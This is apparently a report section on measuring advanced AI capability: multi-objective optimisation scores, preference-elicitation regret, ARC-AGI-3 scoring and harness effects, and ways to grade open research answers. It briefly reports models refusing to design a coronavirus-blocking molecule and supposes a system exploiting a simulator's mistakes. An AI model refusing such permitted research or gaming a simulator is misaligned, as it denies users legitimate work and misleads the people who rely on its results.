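With two objectives, this volume is an area. Suppose two systems design bridges, and each design gets one score for strength and one for cheapness, with higher scores better. System A offers three designs, scoring (2, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 1). System B offers one, scoring (4.5, 4.2). B's design dominates A's middle one but neither of the others. From a reference point of (0, 0), A's region is 5 high for the first two units of strength, 4 high for the next two and 1 high for the last, so its area is 10 + 8 + 1 = 19. B's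 area is 4.5 × 4.2 = 18.9, so A ranks slightly higher on this measure.

Moving the reference point to (1, 0) cuts a strip one unit wide from both regions. The strip is 5 high for A and 4.2 high for B, which leaves A with an area of 14 and B with 14.7. B now wins, although neither system's designs have changed, because the tester raised the minimum strength that counts.

Hypervolume is popular because a set that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) describes it as the only common score with this property. The reference point can change the ranking of two sets only when neither dominates the other, but this will often be the case when both come from good systems.

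A distant reference point favours extreme solutions. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) compares two sets of solutions with two costs each, where lower is better. One set contains only the extremes (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other contains the compromises (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). With the reference point at (6, 6), the compromises score 19 and the extremes 11, but at (11, 11) the extremes score 96 and the compromises 94. A common rule places the point slightly beyond the worst values on the front. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that a weak system's solutions may then fall beyond the reference point and score zero. A tester can guard against both problems by publishing several reference points before the test and requiring a system to pass with every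 one.

Testers usually convert hypervolume to a percentage, but they use different denominators. *Dynamic language model representations for multi-objective reaction optimisation* (2026) divides by the hypervolume of the true front. *LLM-Driven Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithms* (2026) divides by the best result of any algorithm in the comparison, so a system's score can fall when a stronger competitor joins. A system with a hypervolume of 80 would get 100% if its best rival reached 70, but 80% if another rival reached 100. A threshold needs a fixed denominator, such as the hypervolume of the true front or, where nobody knows the true front, that of the best solutions published by a stated date.

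Another measure needs no reference point. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) defines a γ-approximate front as a set that contains, for every solution on the true front, a solution within a factor γ of it on every objective. If the true front in the bridge example were (2, 5), (4.5, 4.2) and (5, 1), system A would achieve a γ of 4.5 / 4 = 1.125 and system B a γ of 5 / 4.2 = 1.19. But ratios depend on where a scale has its zero, so this measure works best for quantities with a natural zero, such as cost and weight.

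### Why many objectives are hard

Suppose two solutions have independent random scores on d objectives. Each has a 1/2 chance of beating the other on any one objective, so the chance that it dominates the other, meaning that it wins on every objective, is 2⁻ᵈ. This is 25% for two objectives and about 0.1% for ten. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) point out in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* that the chance that either one dominates the other is twice as high. With ten objectives, neither solution therefore dominates in 511 of every 512 pairs.

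Allmendinger and colleagues also generated small problems with 1,024 possible solutions each. With two objectives, fewer than 5% of the solutions were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other solution dominated them. The share rose to about half with seven objectives and over 99% with 20. A threshold that required a Pareto-optimal solution to one of these 20-objective problems would be worthless, because a random choice would nearly always pass.

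Hypervolume still separates such solutions, but a fixed pass mark becomes stricter as the number of objectives grows. A solution that falls 10% short of a target on every objective covers 0.9² = 81% of the target's hypervolume with two objectives and 0.9¹⁰ = 35% with ten. Like the number of constraints, the number of objectives is a poor difficulty parameter on its own, because objectives that conflict make the front larger, while an objective that nearly always rises and falls with another adds little.

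A large Pareto front is not much help to a client. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) considers a traveller comparing flights by price, duration, departure time and number of connections, who may still face a long list after discarding every dominated flight. The traveller needs a system that can find good trade-offs and work out which one the traveller wants, and a system could be very good at one of these tasks but very bad at the other.

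### Language models against standard optimisers

Language models are poor at finding trade-offs when they have to do all the calculation themselves. In *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write 20 points along the Pareto front of problems with two objectives. GPT-5.2 Thinking took nearly two minutes per problem and covered 55% to 60% of the reference front's hypervolume. Standard optimisers covered 96% to 99% in half a second. A small model the researchers trained on such problems covered 95% to 98% in 0.16 seconds. DeepSeek-V3, an older model, covered 36% to 41% when it wrote the points directly and 70% to 77% when it could write and run optimisation code.

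Agents do better when they leave the calculation to standard software. In *Agentic Optimization*, Mashak and Schrum (2026) had five models choose and configure established algorithms for four engineering problems: a car body, a mechanical actuator, a power grid and a rocket injector. The four baselines were the same algorithms running without a model, and they could test the same number of designs. On scores combined across the four problems, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.5 matched or beat every baseline. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash beat three baselines but did worse than the best one, SMS-EMOA.

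Qwen beat SMS-EMOA on two of the problems by running SMS-EMOA itself with different settings. Mashak and Schrum think the most likely reason is that Qwen usually kept 50 candidate designs at a time instead of 100, which allowed twice as many rounds of improvement. The baselines ran with default settings, so an engineer who tuned them might have removed much of the advantage.

In *CHICO-Agent*, Wu, Arora and Chhabria (2026) tested an agent against a better-tuned baseline. The agent used GPT-5.3-codex to design processors made of several small chips. The baseline was simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Designs were scored on a weighted sum of energy, area, delay and manufacturing cost. The agent scored better in 20 of 24 cases, even though the researchers had tried 390 settings for the annealing and kept the best result. It was slower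 in 22 cases, taking 3,887 seconds in one where annealing took 29, and it ran up to 100 sub-agents at once. Two of its four losses came when all the objectives had equal weight, which, according to Wu and colleagues, gave the model less guidance.

The margins are smaller in Ghose, Kahng and colleagues (2025), *ORFS-agent*, where an agent built on language models tuned the settings of chip layout software. In the updated results, the agent beat OR-AutoTuner, a standard tuning program, by up to 1.0% on wire length, 1.3% on clock period and 2.7% on a combination of the two, with 40% fewer iterations. Nobody knows the best possible layouts, so 2.7% could be most of the possible improvement or very little of it.

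Both chip studies combine several objectives into one number, so they don't test whether an agent can map a whole Pareto front. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) explains that a weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose three designs score (1, 9), (9, 1) and (4, 4) on two objectives, so that none dominates another. If the weights add up to 1, the (4, 4) design always totals 4 and at least one of the others totals 5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the (4, 4) design.

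In molecule design, a high score may come from memory. Qin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?*, gave an agent built on gpt-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, 50 attempts at each of 23 tasks. Its total score fell from 14.44 to 4.85 when the researchers hid the task names, descriptions and reference molecules. A fixed procedure with no language model, which submitted the reference molecules and then made small changes, scored 12.16. REINVENT, an older specialised program, scored 7.06. The researchers also cite an agent built on the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, whose score fell from 18.12 to 8.50 without task descriptions but stayed above REINVENT's.

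Qin and colleagues also scored molecules on a combination of predicted binding to a protein, drug-likeness and similarity to a starting molecule. Small random changes scored higher than the gpt-4o-mini agent. A threshold should include a random baseline, which is easy to run, though that baseline alone may not be enough. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), a search based on language models gained more hypervolume than both random search and a standard Bayesian optimiser, which uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next trial. To see how much of such a gain comes from search, a tester would also have to hide anything that lets the model recall known drugs.

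In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) disguised test problems by renaming the variables and moving the best solutions, because language models could otherwise solve a textbook test function at the first attempt. On the disguised problems with one objective, an agent with a Bayesian optimiser performed about as well as standard software, while methods that relied on a language model to propose points sometimes did worse than random sampling.

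Tests of molecule design also require a rule for scoring refusals. When Mashak and Schrum asked their agents to design a molecule that would block a coronavirus protein, Gemini refused every time, and GPT refused whenever the run started from molecules already known to work. A company choosing a tool can count a refusal as a failure, but a government that wants to know what malicious users could do with a model would need to test a version that doesn't refuse.

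### Finding out which trade-off a person wants

A tester can measure this ability by giving a simulated client a hidden utility function u, which assigns a value to every option. The system asks questions and then recommends an option x. Its regret is

R = u(x*) − u(x)

where x* is the client's best option. A regret of zero means a perfect recommendation. If the best investment portfolio is worth 0.90 to a client and the system recommends one worth 0.85, its regret is 0.05.

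*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) used this method with five kinds of simulated investor and 75 portfolios. The GUIDE system combines a language model with a statistical model of what the client wants. Its average regret was 0.278 after one question and 0.038 after five, more than 90% below that of two earlier systems. It reached its lowest regret sooner than plain language models for two kinds of investor but had no clear advantage for the other three. For some investors, its regret rose and fell again as it asked more questions, so a threshold should specify how many questions a system may ask.

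GUIDE assumes that a client's utility is a weighted sum, and the simulated investors' hidden utilities were weighted sums too, which probably helped it. Real people also contradict themselves, but *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) explicitly assumes that each client has one true utility function and answers without error. A harder test would include simulated clients whose utilities are not weighted sums and who sometimes contradict themselves.

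Testers can also score the questions themselves. If a client has one of eight equally likely sets of preferences, a yes-or-no question that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while one that splits them seven and one provides about 0.54 bits on average. *BED-LLM* (2025) chooses questions by how much information they are expected to provide. In a test on 200 hidden profiles of people's taste in films, it produced better recommendations than prompting a model to ask good questions. Ceyhan also describes OR-Clarify, a benchmark that checks whether an agent asks the right questions, stops at the right time and avoids silently inventing business rules.

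### When people disagree

Regret is well defined for one person, but a roster affects managers, nurses and patients. Suppose the choice is between a cheap roster, a fair one and a stable one. The managers rank them cheap, fair, stable. The nurses rank them fair, stable, cheap, and the patients rank them stable, cheap, fair. Majority voting with one vote per group produces no best roster, because cheap beats fair, fair beats stable, and stable beats cheap, each by two to one.

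The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. All the rankings may contain ties, but they must cover every option and be consistent, so that anyone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, ranks x at least as high as z. With at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

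- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- No one person's strict preferences always decide the group's.

A numerical score also ranks the options, so the theorem applies to any score that a tester derives from people's rankings alone. The tester has to give up one of the conditions or use information beyond the rankings, and either choice can favour some people over others.

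The theorem doesn't apply to two options, where majority voting satisfies all the conditions. It also doesn't apply if the tester can rule out some combinations of rankings. For example, if the rosters differ only in cost and everyone prefers those closer to their own ideal cost, majority voting with an odd number of voters gives a consistent ranking. The theorem uses only the order of people's preferences, so a tester who also knows how strongly people feel, on a scale that allows comparison between them, can add up their utilities instead.

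But adding up utilities is also a choice. Suppose one roster leaves the nurses with a regret of 0.1 and the patients with 0.5, and another leaves both with 0.35. The first roster has the lower average regret but the higher largest regret. A tester can report each group's regret and check whether the system identified the disagreement. If the groups have agreed on a rule, such as minimising the largest regret, the tester can also check whether the system followed it.

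### A model threshold

The threshold below scores the two abilities separately, and a system has to pass both parts. The numbers are examples.

| Part | Finding trade-offs | Finding out preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 new design problems from 10 fields, with three to five conflicting objectives and disguised names | 200 simulated clients, some with utilities that are not weighted sums and some who contradict themselves |
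| Budget | 500 trial designs per problem | 10 questions per client |
| Baselines | Random search and the best tuned evolutionary and Bayesian optimisers | The best published elicitation system and a plain language model |
| Required level | At least the hypervolume that the best baseline reaches with 50,000 trial designs | Average regret of at most 2% of the gap between the client's best and median options, and lower than both baselines |
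| Safeguard | The system must pass from three reference points published in advance | The tester keeps the utility functions secret |
| Reliability | 90 of 100 problems | 180 of 200 clients, with the 2% limit applied to each |

The tester should first run the baselines with 500 trial designs and drop any problem on which they do almost as well as with 50,000, since matching the 50,000-design results there would show very little.

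As with constraint problems, an ordinary language model with a better solver might pass the test. The simulations are also a weakness, because a molecule with an excellent predicted score may do nothing in a patient, and a system that searches well may be especially good at finding designs that exploit a simulator's mistakes. Simulated clients may also be easier to understand than real ones.

The threshold also assumes that the system is given the list of objectives. A system could pass by finding the best compromises between a bridge's strength and cost without asking whether ships have to fit underneath. Because each client is a single person, passing would also not show that the system could choose a roster that managers, nurses and patients would all accept.

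## Rapid model-building in unknown environments

In an unknown environment, a system has neither the rules that a hospital scheduling system starts with nor the objectives that a design system starts with. It has to try actions, observe the results, build a model of how its surroundings respond, work out what to aim for and then achieve it. An engineer who takes over an old chemical plant without a manual is in a similar position. Turning every valve a hundred times would show what they all do, but each turn costs money and some are dangerous, so a good engineer learns enough from a few turns.

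### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet made this kind of learning the definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. Roughly, each task contributes this amount to the score:

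generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two people learn to play a new card game equally well in 20 hands. One has played similar games for years, and the other has never held a card. By Chollet's definition, the second is more intelligent, because that person started out knowing less. The definition also explains why Chollet distrusts high scores on familiar tasks, which a developer can achieve with enough training data.

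Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, as with the Legg-Hutter score. The practical substitute was a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. The best models now score above 90% on both.

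The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third ARC-AGI test, suggests that training on similar puzzles helped AI models with ARC-AGI-2. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in the grids by the colours ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions.

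### What a player sees

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based games. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, published 25 of them as a demonstration and keeps 110 private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and reserves the other 55 for its competition.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no instructions, not even about what counts as winning.

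An invented example shows the four abilities that the test is meant to measure. The player presses each key and finds that four of them move a blue square (exploration). After a few more moves, the player concludes that walls stop the square and that touching a yellow patch rotates a nearby shape (modelling). The player sees a second shape in a corner and guesses that the two have to match (goal-setting). The player then finds a route that crosses the patch the right number of times, and changes the route if something unexpected happens (planning and execution). SuperARC tests only something like modelling, because the system being tested takes no actions.

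The designers tried to remove any advantage from general knowledge, so the games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist, fall and bump into each other.

The games also have to differ from one another. To check this, the designers looked for a single program that could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

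Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction that a player might pass by luck, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Random play should solve a later level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

### How the score works

ARC Prize counts every action on a player's first encounter with a game, including the ones spent exploring. An action is a move that the game registers, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without affecting its score. For each completed level, the score is

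S = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores (1/2)² = 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The square is there to penalise systems that try everything until something works.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. A level score can't exceed 115%, and a game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The example below uses five levels, as the report's examples do, although the real games have at least six.

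| Level | Baseline actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 115% (capped) | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 |

The game score is (1 + 0.5 + 3 + 4.6) / 15 = 60.7%. Perfect play on the first four levels could have earned at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* report gives a different result because it applies the cap of 1.15 before squaring. This allows a level score of 132%, which would raise the example to 65.3%. The report's text and ARC Prize's scoring guide both give 115% as the maximum. Anyone who copies a scoring rule into a contract or law should check the formula against the examples.

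ARC Prize also stops a model that takes more than five times the baseline on any level, because a full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The organisation says this has a negligible effect on scores, since a level finished that slowly scores less than 4%. But a player must finish each level to reach the next. A model that needed six times the baseline on the first level of a five-level game and then matched the baseline on the rest would score 93.5% without the cutoff and zero with it. The rule therefore penalises a system that explores slowly at first and then plays well.

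### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game, without instructions. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

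This is the basis for the claim that people can solve 100% of the games, which doesn't mean that a typical person can. The published data cover 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People finished the game in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed it to the median player and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize had found a level where an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from matching the baseline, however well they played afterwards. Under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level would score below 100% overall, even if they easily beat it on every other level. Together,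 the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

The median covers only people who completed the level, so on the last level of the game that 2 of 14 people finished, the baseline is the slower of those two. If only two or three people finish a level, the median player is still the second-best, and the new rule gives the same baseline as the old one. "Median human" therefore means something close to a typical player on an easy level but a strong one on a hard level.

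A forum post, *momom2's shortform*, objects that these rules guarantee high human scores, penalize performance below the human level and prevent the test from measuring performance above it. ARC Prize published the rules, so readers could check them, but the headline comparison was lopsided. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. A threshold of "the average person" would therefore be about half the score that ARC Prize treats as human level, at least on the public games.

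### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in late March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in early September, a little over five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing memory.

Later models did as well or better. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2, both in November. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports much lower corresponding scores for several models in the standard harness.

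| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |

The test still separates weaker models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scores 89% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

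At its highest reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

The model's notes suggest that it was building a model of each game. It recorded positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand, such as an instruction to extend one mechanism to length 3 and then retract another to length 2. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze and then added programs for fighting guards and tracking patrols. Another program compared predictions with what happened on the screen. This is better evidence of understanding than the score alone, because a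 wrong model of the rules would have produced wrong predictions.

### How much of the score comes from the harness

The standard harness handicapped OpenAI's earlier models in two ways. After each action, it discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the move and a brief note. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames, and a game can take hundreds of moves. OpenAI compares this to working out the game from scratch on every turn.

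OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings it already used in its products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The same kind of harness produced GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. In that harness, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less. The harness can distort comparisons between models too. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness is still a very large improvement over Sol's score.

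A harness can also contain the answer. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from zero to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. Much of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to the people who designed the harness's strategy.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, but still believes that a future AGI should be able to pass in the standard one, where a model has to decide which notes to keep.

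The provider's harness seems the fairer comparison with people, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. It is also the better choice for a threshold meant to warn of danger, since users will normally have the model's memory features switched on. The standard harness is more useful for ranking models from different companies.

### A test that stops at the human level

The rules of ARC-AGI-3 require almost no human knowledge, but the test still depends on people in three ways. Its score compares systems with human players. Its games rely on assumptions about objects and space that people make naturally. ARC Prize also discarded any game that fewer than two people could finish, so every game is within human ability, and even a perfect score could not show that a system can learn something people can't.

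The cap also stops the score from measuring how far ahead a system is. Without it, a system that used half the baseline number of actions would score 400% on a level, and one that used a tenth would score 10,000%. With the cap, both score 115% on the level and can score 100% for the game. GPT-6 Astra's lead over people is visible only because ARC Prize also published the action counts. A superintelligence threshold that uses such games should set the required level in actions and not cap the measured lead.

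Counting only actions also ignores how much money a system uses. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The model learned from less experience than the human players but cost much more. For the engineer in the chemical plant, saving actions may be worth almost any price, but a company with a cheap simulator might prefer a system that takes ten times as many actions at a hundredth of the cost.

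### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards that, but not AGI, and says it made clear at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals, and rules that always produce the same result from the same move. The real world is more complex and has no built-in end point.

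These are good reasons, because a person who learns a new job has to deal with colleagues who change their minds, accidents, and goals that nobody has fully worked out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Chollet argued at the launch that a true AGI would eventually solve these games because ordinary people can. By this argument, success is necessary for AGI, but a system might succeed without being an AGI.

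If failing the test rules a system out but passing doesn't rule it in, the test can only show that a system falls below the threshold. Anyone defining a threshold has to say beforehand what else a system must do, or each pass will lead to a new test. ARC Prize plans a successor test, ARC-AGI-4, for the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require systems to come up with new ideas as well as use known ones.

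### An ideal learner as the baseline

A task-class criterion would replace the human baseline with the fewest actions that any learner could need. ARC Prize already estimates something similar, the shortest route through a game for a player who knows all the rules. Its software maps the positions a player can reach and the moves that connect them. If the map is complete, a computer can find the shortest route exactly. But that route isn't a fair target for a newcomer, who has to use actions to learn the rules.

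Suppose a room has eight buttons and one of them opens the door. A player who knows the right button needs one press. A newcomer who considers all eight equally likely needs (1 + 2 + … + 8) / 8 = 4.5 presses on average, and no strategy for pressing the buttons can lower that average.

Suppose there is also a lever that lights up four buttons, including the right one. Pulling it does nothing to the door, but the newcomer then needs only 3.5 actions on average, one to pull the lever and 2.5 to find the right button. An ideal learner explores when it expects the information to save more actions than it takes to get.

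The general rule is

V(s, B) = 1 + min over actions of the average of V(s′, B′)

Here s is the current position and B is the set of rules that could still be true, with their probabilities. V is the average number of actions still needed to complete the level, and is zero once it is complete. After an action, the learner sees the result, moves to position s′ and drops any rules that the result contradicts, which leaves B′.

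This calculation grows quickly. If there are 100 possible sets of rules, the sets not yet ruled out could form any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, and the tester may need a value for each combination in every position. The number of possible moves is also a problem. In a game where the player can click on any of 4,096 cells, there are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of five clicks.

A counting argument like the one for hidden hospital rules can't rule out a learner that needs almost no exploration here. A yes-or-no answer provides a single bit, but a frame with 4,096 cells and 16 colours could in principle provide 16,384 bits, so a single action might reveal every rule at once.

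The answer also depends on what the learner expects. Suppose one of the eight buttons is the same colour as the door, and the newcomer gives it a 50% chance of being the right one and divides the rest equally among the other seven. Without the lever, the average falls from 4.5 presses to 3 if those chances are right. Someone has to choose the chances, as with AIXI's reference machine.

A tester can avoid this by generating the games from a fixed list of rules with stated probabilities. If the generator is public, though, developers can train on millions of its games, and the test will measure how well a system learns games of a familiar kind. If the generator is secret, the ideal learner knows the probabilities and the real system doesn't, so part of the gap between them may be impossible to close.

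It is often enough to put lower and upper bounds on the number of actions an ideal learner needs. Averaged over many games, an ideal learner can't need fewer actions than a player who knows the rules, or more than a real system that finishes every game. Suppose the informed player needs 20 actions on average and the system needs 30. The ideal is then between 20 and 30, so the system uses at most 50% more actions than the ideal. This range serves the same purpose as the lower bound for a hospital roster, but it is of little use for games that need far more exploration than execution.

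### A model threshold

The wording below uses this idea and includes games that people can't solve. The numbers are again examples.

| Part | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To detect a system that learns unfamiliar environments far faster than people |
| Environments | 200 new games that independent designers keep secret, including 100 that none of 20 experienced players could finish in a day |
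| Instructions | The available actions, but no rules or goal |
| Harness | The developer's general-purpose harness, fixed before the test, with nothing made for games of this kind |
| Scoring | All actions on the first attempt, divided by the actions in the shortest known solution |
| Required level | A ratio of at most 3 |
| Reliability | At least 90 of the 100 easier games and 90 of the 100 harder ones |
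| Budget | 24 hours and $1,000 of computing per game |
| Who decides | A tester with no financial interest in the result |

The designers have to record a winning run for each game, which proves that a solution exists even if no player found it, but not that anyone could learn the game. If a door opens only after a secret sequence of 12 presses on five keys, there are about 244 million possible sequences, and without clues even an ideal learner would need luck to find the right one. A tester who includes games beyond human ability therefore needs evidence that the games contain enough clues to be learned.

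A tester can check whether the game gives enough clues by having several AI systems play versions with different colours, layouts and codes. If a system repeatedly finishes new versions in few actions, the clues must be there. If every system fails, the tester can't tell whether the game lacks clues or is too hard for them.

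## Research problems without a known method or answer

Discoveries are a large part of what people hope for from a superintelligence, so the author of a threshold may want to include research problems that no person has solved. The designer of an unfamiliar game can record a winning run before testing anyone, but an open problem has no known solution to record and may not have one at all. The tester then needs another way to tell whether an answer is right.

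### Five ways to grade an answer

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, but a computer can check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million simple steps. Nobody had found such a grid until August 2026, when a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude.

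This method suits problems that ask for an object, such as a network or a formula. It fails if the object doesn't exist, because a program that recognises a solution can't prove that there is none. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites an estimate that 10–40% of the problems in one such collection are unsolvable. Some checks also don't prove that an answer is correct. HorizonMath, a set of 101 open problems, accepts some formulas if they match a known value to many decimal places, but a close match can be a coincidence. For example, e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number but isn't one.

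Most open problems in mathematics require a proof instead of an object. A tester can require the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of the kernel, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Proofs that haven't been checked this way carry a higher risk of error. OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof.

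Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended question. In Lean's main library, any number divided by zero equals zero, so a carelessly written conjecture may have a counterexample that no mathematician would accept. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously solved only four of those. One problem used the word "density", which has several meanings. The agent proved the claim under one meaning and disproved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

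Lean can't check most claims about the physical world, but a tester can ask for predictions and score them once the events have happened. This works well for weather, epidemics and elections, but badly for rare events. A disaster with a 2% chance each year has an 82% chance of not happening in a given decade, so ten years of scores would barely separate a forecaster who says 2% from one who says 1%. Using past events saves time, but the outcomes may be in the system's training data. A published forecast can also change what happens, as when a predicted bank run frightens depositors.

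Experiments are well suited to testing designs and treatments. If a system designs a battery that holds twice as much energy as any existing one, an engineer can measure this without understanding how the system produced the design. The main drawbacks are that experiments can be slow and expensive. Useless drugs can also appear to work by chance. If a system proposes 100 of them and each trial has a 5% false-positive rate, about five will appear to work. An experiment also covers only what the tester measures, so a one-year trial can't reveal harm that appears after 20 years.

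A tester can also use problems that somebody has solved but not published. In the second round of First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, contributors supplied ten such problems from their own research. The organisers ran four AI systems on them, and thirty referees graded 39 submissions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission passed. This method works for almost any subject, and the tester knows that each problem has a solution. But people have already solved all the problems, so the test, like ARC-AGI-3, can't show whether a system can solve problems that people can't.

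### ASI-Bench

*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) has superintelligence in its name but relies on hidden reference results. It gave AI agents 60 research projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours building it, starting from more than 1,300 candidate ideas.

Each project has four versions with the same data and scoring but different amounts of guidance. In one project, the agent gets snapshots of a changing pattern and has to predict a later snapshot. The first version supplies the equation behind the pattern and a detailed procedure for solving it. The second describes only the type of equation and some suitable methods. The third gives just the data and the goal, and the fourth adds distractions, such as bad suggestions and chatter about sports.

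| System | Full procedure | Method only | Neither | Neither, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra effort) | 71.78 | 49.57 | 51.60 | 50.41 |
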